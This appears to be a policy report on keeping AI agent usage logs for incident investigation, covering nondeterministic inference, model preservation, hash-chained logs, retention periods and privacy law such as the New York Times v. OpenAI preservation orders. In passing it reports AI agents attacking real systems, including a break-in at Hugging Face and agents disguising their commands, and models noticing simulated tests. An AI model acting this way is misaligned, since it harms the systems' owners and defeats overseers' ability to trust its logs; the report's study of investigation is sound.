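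The surrounding software can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for about two months that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. The complaints were justified, but Willison (2026) notes that the models had not caused the problem. Anthropic had made three changes to the software around them. It had changed the default amount of reasoning. On April 16, it also added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter, which reduced coding quality. The third change, on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

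According to Anthropic, it began to look into the reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) attributes this to staff using different builds of the software, a bug that appeared only in stale sessions, and tests too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. It showed Claude doing less research before it edited code, and the symptoms closely matched what Anthropic later found. Someone who had recorded only the model's name would have rerun that model with the wrong software. The recorded name may also be wrong if a reseller supplied a different model.

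### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even with all these records, a rerun may not produce the same text. Reusing the seed repeats the random choice of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed does not prevent numerical differences, which come from the way servers share their chips among customers.

Computers round the numbers they work with, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ typically gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for each token. To save time, the server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the chips may group the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on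 how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, where the software always chooses the most likely token. The company asked a model a thousand times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman at this setting and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

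After such a split, the texts tend to diverge further because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared outputs from a server handling one request at a time with outputs from a busy one. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then diverged rapidly. One different word may not matter in an essay, but in an agent's work it could be the name of a different database.

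Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip, so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. All thousand texts then came out the same, but the model ran more slowly. A job that took 26 seconds with ordinary software took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models.

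Since then, engineers have brought the cost down:

- Gond and colleagues found that a single request in SGLang's deterministic mode slowed everyone else in its batch. With eleven requests running, throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their own system generates text in the fast way and then rechecks it in short stretches with a fixed order of additions, redoing any stretch that doesn't match. An operator can switch the checking on only for requests that need it, such as audits.
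- *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable outputs mainly by controlling how the server schedules requests, on the view that kernels fully independent of the batch are more than the task requires.
- The Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) how it built deterministic kernels for both training and use, with minimal loss of speed.
- In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported response times only 1.04 to 1.17 times those of ordinary serving, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. They also measured what ordinary serving does to accuracy tests: a change in load alone altered the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

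*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is "a tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit. But this helps an investigator only if the deterministic mode was on when the incident happened. If the shop's agent ran on an ordinary server, the result depended on the batch *B*, which nobody could restore without a record of what other customers were sending that night. The guarantee also applies only to a particular combination of hardware, software and settings. A company that moves to new chips may no longer be able to reproduce its old runs exactly, even if it has kept every model.

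### Many reruns instead of one exact copy

An exact rerun is useful for checking a log. If the named model, given the recorded input, reproduces the recorded output to the last character, the log is very likely genuine. But the rerun reveals little about why the agent acted as it did, because it only repeats the outcome. To find causes, investigators usually need to know how often the agent would do the same thing and what would have changed its behaviour. They can find out by running the model many times with different random choices, and small numerical differences hardly matter in those runs.

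The shop's investigator could rerun the agent from just before the deletion, 200 times with the original wiki page and 200 times with a corrected one. If the agent deletes the database in 120 of the first runs and 6 of the second, the wiki page is a major cause. If the counts are 120 and 115, the investigator should look for another cause.

The more times an investigator reruns the model, the rarer the behaviour they can rule out. If the agent deletes the database with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no deletion in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%, so an investigator who sees no deletion in 300 runs can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

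Repeated runs of one Anthropic incident showed that the company's internal research model may have stopped its attack through luck. The model had stopped after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic took some comfort from this. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten further actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The real name did make a difference, because the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one.

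The results depend on where a replay begins. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits into the Mythos 5 transcript. The model stopped 90% of the time when the replay began right after the reminder, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A replay from the middle of a harmful run also includes the model's earlier actions, which may make it more likely to continue.

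Starting afresh in a simulated environment avoids that, but the model may notice the simulation. Anthropic built such a test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that something in the scenario was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the rates to real systems. Reruns show what the agent tends to do, but no number of them can establish what it did on a particular night, so the log is still needed as evidence.

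### Keeping retired models

Developers regularly replace their models, so an investigator who arrives a year later may find that the model involved is no longer available. Anyone may have kept a copy of an open-weight model, but only the developer can preserve a closed one.

Anthropic promised in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything they had seen at other AI labs.

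A model's weights are cheap to store, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Keeping the model ready for use is expensive, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in the company's app and others can request it through the API. The company has not committed to doing the same for every later model.

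Anthropic's reasons for the policy include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare. The policy doesn't mention incident investigations, and it gives outside investigators no right to use what Anthropic stores. As worded, it may also exclude versions that were only tested. One of the attacks on real systems, in January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training was complete. Anthropic had evidently kept the checkpoint, because it could still query that version after discovering the incident in August.

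Weights alone don't preserve the agent, as the Claude Code episode shows. To be able to repeat an old run, a developer also has to archive the system prompts, scaffolding and serving software, and record when each was in use. A stored copy of a model can be stolen, so there may be a case for destroying the copy if the model is sufficiently dangerous.

### Detecting changes to a log

An investigator also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log, especially if it comes from a company that might be at fault. A hash chain can provide part of that assurance. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a sound function, finding another text with the same hash is impractical. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the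 previous entry's hash.

Here are three entries from the shop's log, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Time | Entry | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:17 | Agent reads the wiki page | This entry | 7c1e |
| 2:19 | Server reports 0 connections to "customers_old" | This entry and 7c1e | b04a |
| 2:21 | Agent deletes "customers_old" | This entry and b04a | 52d9 |

Suppose someone at the shop wants to blame the model and changes the 2:19 entry so that the server appears to have reported 14 connections. This changes the entry's hash from b04a to, say, e6f3. But the software used b04a to calculate the hash of the 2:21 entry, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch.

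A careful forger would also recalculate the later hashes, producing a consistent chain that no longer ends in 52d9. The shop therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control at regular intervals. If the developer had received 52d9 at 2:30, the developer could use it to detect the forgery. Without an outside copy, whoever controls the log can rebuild all of it, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid.

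The outside party needs only the hash, so a developer working under zero data retention could in principle keep hashes of a customer's transcripts and later use them to check the copy the customer produced. The software should mix a random value into each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it. The hashes would be useless if the customer had deleted its copy, since no one can recover a conversation from a hash.

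A hash chain can't reveal events that never entered the log. If an employee had deleted the database by typing the command on the server, the agent's log would contain nothing about it, and every hash would still match. The same would be true if someone had switched off logging at 2:20 and turned it on again five minutes later. The software could write an entry every minute to make such a gap visible, but those entries wouldn't show what happened during the gap.

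The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Hashing the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands would have preserved the deception. To expose it, an investigator would need something like the server's list of the commands it received.

### How much storage, and for how long

Cost is an obvious objection to keeping complete logs, but for text the storage is modest. Suppose a company handles a million agent runs a day, each with 200,000 tokens of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

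1,000,000 × 200,000 × 4 bytes = 800 billion bytes, or 0.8 terabytes a day

Over 30 days that comes to 24 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. Six months would take about 146 terabytes and two years about 584.

These figures leave out images and backup copies, and they assume that the company stores each piece of text once. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. If runs have 50 steps of equal length, a log that keeps every prompt in full stores about 25 times as much text, or roughly 20 terabytes a day. The company can avoid most of this extra storage by storing only the new text at each step, as long as it can rebuild the exact prompts later.

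Searching the logs may well cost more than storing them. Anthropic's July review relied on AI agents to search for relevant runs. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

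How long a company keeps its records matters more than how much it records. If nothing has flagged an event, the company will delete the record when the retention period ends, so the event can be investigated only if someone discovers it before then. Some laws set minimum retention periods. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. A malfunction like the shop's deletion doesn't necessarily breach any policy, so its record would probably be kept for only 30 days.

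The table applies three windows to recent cases, as if each company had deleted its records on that schedule.

| Event | Discovery delay | 30 days | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face from July 11, traced by OpenAI to its own agents on July 20 | 9 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Claude Code bug of March 26, fixed on April 10 | At most 15 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
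| Earliest incident in Anthropic's first review, April to July | At least 12 weeks | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Attack by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January to August | Between six and eight months | Lost | Lost | Kept |

In the two cases with short delays, somebody outside the company had noticed a problem. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in, and users had been complaining about Claude Code. In both of the slower cases, Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own transcripts. A 30-day window may therefore be enough when a victim complains quickly to the right company, but not when the harm is hidden or the victim doesn't know whom to ask.

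Four cases are too few to show how long discovery usually takes, and they probably make it look shorter than it is, because all four came to light while the records still existed. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an incident that only those logs could reveal will not appear in a table like this one unless someone finds it before then.

A retention window can also cut off the start of an incident. If an agent misbehaves every day for three months and someone notices on the last day, a 30-day log contains only the final third. The investigator could see what the agent was doing by then, but the company would already have deleted the record of the change that started it, perhaps a new system prompt or a planted document.

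## The privacy and security costs of keeping usage records

Keeping the logs for two years would have preserved the evidence in all four of those cases, and the disks would have cost little. The more serious drawback is the risk to the privacy and security of the people whose words and affairs are in the logs.

### What prompts reveal

A phone record shows a number, a time and perhaps a place, but a prompt often also shows why the person wanted help. People get better answers from a chatbot when they describe their circumstances, so someone writing to a landlord may paste in the lease, the unpaid bills and the diagnosis that led to those bills. In OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, lists files, credentials, searches and payment information among the things people entrust to ChatGPT. An agent's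 log also contains whatever its tools returned. If a shop uses an agent to deal with customers, the log would hold the addresses and complaints of people who may not know that an AI dealt with them.

People can still be identified from usage records after their names are deleted. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days, two New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

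A few ordinary facts can identify the person behind a usage record. In a town of 10,000 people, knowing someone's sex leaves about 5,000 candidates, and also knowing their year of birth leaves roughly 60. If one person in a hundred does the same job, knowing the job as well probably leaves only one. A single conversation can easily mention all three facts, and software that searches for names and phone numbers would miss them all.

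### Exposure, staff access, self-censorship and legal demands

Anyone who keeps usage records may accidentally expose them. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted the company. Later that year Forbes reported that Google's search results included more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, because Grok's "share" button had created public pages.

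The retention window limits how much a thief can take. If traffic is steady, a company that keeps chats for two years holds about 24 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. The logs most useful to an investigator are also the most useful to an intruder. The log of the shop's database deletion would include the administrator's password that the agent had found, so anyone who stole the log could break into the server too.

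A company's workers can read users' stored conversations without any security breach. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

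Project Lily was meant to improve the model, not to investigate incidents. But a chat stored for one purpose can be used for others unless something prevents it. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes some barriers for the business data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days. By default, no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for instance when an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The log won't stop a reviewer from misusing what they read, but it would show who had read it.

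People may also write less freely if they think somebody is keeping a record. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about a fifth after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, although reading the articles was legal. In a 2008 survey of about 1,000 Germans, taken soon after their country began to require phone companies to keep call records, around half said the law would deter them from contacting a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor by phone or email. Penney's figures are better evidence than the survey, which was commissioned by campaigners against the law and asked about intentions.

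The evidence for chatbots is thinner. The Decoder reported that after a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep deleted chats, people on LinkedIn and X advised others not to share sensitive data with ChatGPT, and some companies saw a possible breach of contract. These reactions show alarm but don't establish how many people changed what they wrote. If many did, investigators would also lose records of the conversations in which users were most exposed to harm.

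Finally, police and litigants can demand whatever a company has stored. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of several child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The agents were investigating a serious crime and had one suspect in mind, but a civil lawsuit can reach the conversations of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

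### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for training models on its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers that later joined also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, which makes the stored answers evidence.

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said that it would. Wang then ordered the company to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

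OpenAI objected that it had already kept tens of billions of conversations, and that a few more would add nothing. Wang responded in an order of May 16 with a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete more than others do, the remaining chats will understate the infringement, even if there are billions of them. District Judge Sidney Stein agreed in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The same bias would affect an inquiry into a harmful agent, because its operator has more reason than anyone to delete its history.

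Large organisations could mostly avoid the order, but individuals who had deleted their chats could not. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers on ordinary terms. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, and it didn't affect API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no data to preserve for them. OpenAI held the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing on May 27, Wang stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public.

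The preservation order lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, most of them little-known news sites.

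By then the two sides were arguing about how many chats the publishers could see. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI, and later 120 million, according to The Decoder. The two sides settled on a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. It offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and to supply general statistics on the rest, but the publishers refused.

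On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders to produce all 20 million chat logs, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* notes that OpenAI's search proposal also failed. According to the law firm Jones Walker, chats that don't mention the Times could still matter because a broad range of answers might show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work or replaces it. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material. He also distinguished chats from wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

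After OpenAI produced the sample, Wang ordered it in March 2026 to hand over another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for misconduct. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the publishers' claim that an employee's testimony contradicted what the company had said about its ability to search its data. Brittain adds their allegation that OpenAI had deleted billions of relevant chats or made them unsearchable. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, mentions another allegation that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations for its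 own checks before the lawsuit. If that is true, OpenAI's objection that de-identifying chats would be a heavy burden looks much weaker.

These accusations come from one side of the lawsuit. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI maintains that it complied with the order and accuses the Times of invading users' privacy. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting in early November 2026 for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial.

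### Proportionality

Much of this argument was about proportionality. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can demand relevant evidence only in proportion to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information and its resources, how much the evidence would help to settle the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Access to the information favoured the publishers, because only OpenAI had the logs. The burden included the risk to the privacy of millions of people who had no lawyer in the case.

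European law sets a stricter test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on privacy only if it is provided for by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary, and does no harm out of proportion to its benefit. Storing the data counts as an interference even if nobody reads it. Wang's assurance that access to the chats would be restricted would therefore have addressed only part of a European court's concern.

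Companies that handle personal data in the EU must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Three of its principles bear directly on logs:

- Purpose limitation means that a company must state why it collects data and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. If the shop keeps transcripts to investigate malfunctions, it can't simply use them for marketing.
- Data minimisation restricts the company to what the purpose requires. An inquiry into refunds may need the order number but not the customer's date of birth.
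- Storage limitation means that the company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the company has to justify its own.

These rules allow activity logs but forbid keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful. The right to have data erased also doesn't apply where a company needs the data for a legal claim, so European law allows companies to preserve particular records. Users should know about all this in advance. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data must inform them.

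### Whether the telecoms rulings apply to AI logs

The EU Court of Justice has dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what they said. Companies had to keep the records for six months to two years so that police could use them later.

| Case | What the court decided |
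|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Struck down the directive, which covered practically everyone in Europe without any link to serious crime and put too few limits on access |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Barred member states from imposing the same general retention through national law, but allowed targeted retention to fight serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Allowed general retention for a limited time under a serious threat to national security, and allowed authorities to order a quick freeze of existing data |
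| *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022) | Refused general retention in a murder case, but accepted that a freeze could cover the victim and other people besides the suspect |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Rejected a German law that kept most records for only ten weeks and location data for four |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Allowed the use of stored internet addresses to identify copyright infringers, if companies store them so that nobody can build a profile of a person's life |

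The rulings do not necessarily make routine logging of AI use unlawful in Europe, because some of the premises they depend on do not hold for AI.

In all these cases, a state had compelled companies to keep the data or wanted to use what they had kept. A developer that keeps chats for 30 days under its own policy has to satisfy the GDPR instead. The rulings would apply much more directly to a law that forced all AI companies to store their users' chats. *SpaceNet* suggests that such a law might be unlawful even if it required storage for only a few weeks.

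The court also objected to collecting data on people with no connection to any crime. This objection applies strongly to consumer chatbots, since OpenAI reports more than a billion weekly users. It is much weaker for many business agents, such as one that tidies up a company's servers, because the logs are mostly about the servers.

AI logs reveal more about people than phone records did, because they contain content. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court found that metadata could support very precise conclusions about people's private lives, but held that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it gave no access to content. In *Schrems* (2015), the same court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates that essence.

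One reply, similar to Stein's remark about wiretaps, is that a phone company carries conversations between other people, whereas a chatbot's provider has to process a message in order to answer it. That justifies having a machine read the message briefly, but it would be a poor argument for keeping the message for six months.

The court's preferred alternative, a quick freeze, is also harder to apply to AI. It works for phones partly because phone companies keep some records for billing anyway. An AI provider operating under zero data retention has no content to freeze. A short default retention period is therefore easier to justify as necessary for AI than it was for phone calls.

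The purpose also differs, because police used phone records to find out what a person had done, while someone investigating a malfunction wants to know what the agent did and can often manage without the user's name. That makes the investigation less intrusive, but the court might well rank product safety below the fight against serious crime, and even that did not justify general retention. On balance, the argument against blanket retention is stronger for consumer chats than it was for phone records, but much weaker for a company's logs of its own agents or for short retention periods with a stated purpose.

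### Less invasive designs

The simplest protection is to replace account names with codes and store the key elsewhere. An investigator can still see that one account sent forty requests, and can ask for the name if it becomes important. The codes keep a curious employee from looking up a neighbour, but they don't protect someone who can be recognised from the text, as Thelma Arnold was.

Removing details from the text as well protects people better but destroys evidence. In the Times case, the publishers complained that billions of redactions had obscured the names of news outlets and journalists that they needed to search for, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. In a prompt-injection case, the same kind of software might remove the email address the hidden instructions came from. Completely separating a chat from its account would also make it hard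 to trace and warn the user if a reviewer found evidence of harm. OpenAI (2025) describes how it disconnects chats from user accounts in this way before training on them.

Another approach is to delete almost everything after a short time and freeze particular records once someone suspects a problem. A freeze can't recover what the provider has already deleted, so records from the start of a long incident may still be missing. The 2025 agreement on about 90 domains is a working example of a targeted freeze, and it is far less intrusive than the order it replaced. But the publishers could name those domains because they were public, while the victim of an anonymous agent wouldn't know which account to name.

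A freeze could instead cover a type of use, such as every run in which one version of a model called the refund tool during a particular two-week period. It would cover some innocent customers' records, but far fewer than a general order would, and investigators could use it before they had a suspect. It would still fail if nobody noticed the problem in time, as with the incidents that Anthropic found months later.

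Aggregated summaries could help people to notice sooner. Anthropic's system, which *Clio* (2024) introduced, looks for patterns across millions of conversations so that people don't have to read them. It works in stages:

1. A small model writes a short description of each chat, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats.
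3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and 3 or above is acceptable.

If hundreds of shops' agents began refunding the wrong customers, a summary might reveal the problem but couldn't show its cause, because it contains no sequence of actions or tool results. The rule that protects individuals also hides rare events. The software would discard the group containing a unique attack like the one on Hugging Face.

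The summaries aren't completely safe either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding malicious chats to the ones it was analysing. Their targets were invented medical conversations mixed with real chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they did. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers had been unable to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers hadn't considered an attacker who could plant conversations. That objection matters more now that Anthropic has begun letting outside researchers use the system and has published some of the summaries.

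They argue that only a formal guarantee would be enough, and name a system called URANIA that provides one. The usual guarantee is differential privacy. A program *M* that produces summaries has it if, for any two sets of logs *D* and *D′* that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results *S*,

*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)*

Adding or removing one conversation can hardly change what the program publishes. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of this protection, and a smaller ε protects better. If ε is 1 and an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain conversation is in the logs, no published result can raise that estimate above about 2.7%.

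Programs achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. To publish a count at ε = 0.1, a standard method typically adds or subtracts around 14. That barely changes a count of 5,000 failed refunds but makes a count of 3 uninformative. This limitation is built into the guarantee, which hides whether any particular event happened, often the very thing an investigator needs to find out.

Summaries of either kind therefore can't replace logs, but a company could use them to decide which logs to keep. If a summary showed a strange rise in refunds in the second week of a 30-day retention window, the company could preserve the relevant transcripts before deleting the rest.

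OpenAI plans to go further than any of these designs. In November 2025 it announced that it was developing encryption that would make chats unreadable even to OpenAI, with automated systems to detect serious misuse. The company would then have very little readable data to lose in a breach or hand over to a court, and the user might have the only readable copy.

### When the user or the family wants the log

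The privacy concerns discussed so far favor keeping less data, but people who appear in usage logs have sometimes been harmed and may want someone to read the logs.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They relied heavily on those chats when they sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. A family in that position needs the company's records as well as the conversations, because only the company can say what its systems detected and what they did about it.

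The privacy question is harder when the person harmed didn't own the account. In August 2025 a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate had excerpts of his chats he had posted online, but said OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. Reading that history would expose a dead man's private thoughts, but it might be the only way to learn what the chatbot had told him about her.

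Laws on access to a dead person's records vary. The GDPR gives living people a right to a copy of their data, but it doesn't protect the dead and lets each country set its own rules for their data. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that the parents of a 15-year-old girl had inherited her Facebook account and could read her messages to find out whether she had taken her own life. Most US states have a law on digital estates that generally lets an executor read a dead person's messages only if that person had agreed. Legislators wrote these laws with email and social media in mind, so it is unclear how they apply to chatbots.

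Companies could do more without waiting for the law. They could let users export their chats with any warnings the system raised, choose a longer retention window, and name someone who may see the record after their death. If a bereaved relative requests the record, the company could freeze it immediately and let a court decide whether to disclose it. Freezing the record costs little and prevents a permanent deletion, and the company can lift the freeze later.

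When a user deletes conversations before dying, the family may want to know what happened even though the user apparently did not want them to. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, which gives relatives very little time to ask for them. A freeze on deletion would at least let a judge weigh the two wishes, but only if the relatives knew the account existed.

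## Who should hold the records of business use

Most chatbot users have to accept the retention period the developer sets, but a bank or a hospital can refuse to buy. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, and many large customers objected. By the start of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems that leave the records with the customer.

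There are three possible arrangements. The provider, meaning the developer or cloud platform that runs the model, can keep the prompts and outputs. The customer can keep them while automated checks run on the stored copies. Or the provider can discard them after answering, which leaves no copy unless the customer has chosen to keep one.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic offers it to some business users of Claude Code, but may still store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. If a customer turns on prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, Anthropic temporarily stores some metadata and a hashed form of the prompts. The agreement doesn't cover usage metrics that the customer chooses to log, and may not cover text sent to other websites during a web search. An investigator might find these fragments, but couldn't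 reconstruct a transcript from them.

Both OpenAI and AWS make an exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind, so it keeps flagged images for staff to review and report, even for customers with zero data retention. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock may block the request, and AWS may store the flagged input or output, review it solely to determine whether it is abuse material, and report it to the authorities.

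A company can apply this exception and still discard nearly everything else, because software can flag an image without knowing what else the customer sent. Anthropic argues that content should be kept because many cyberattacks can't be recognised this way.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, whether they bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It did not affect older models, or consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

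Amazon's customers had a particular complaint because their content had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model on Bedrock. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), they could use the new models only if they chose a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that this destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral party between companies and model developers.

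InfoQ reports several practical objections as well:

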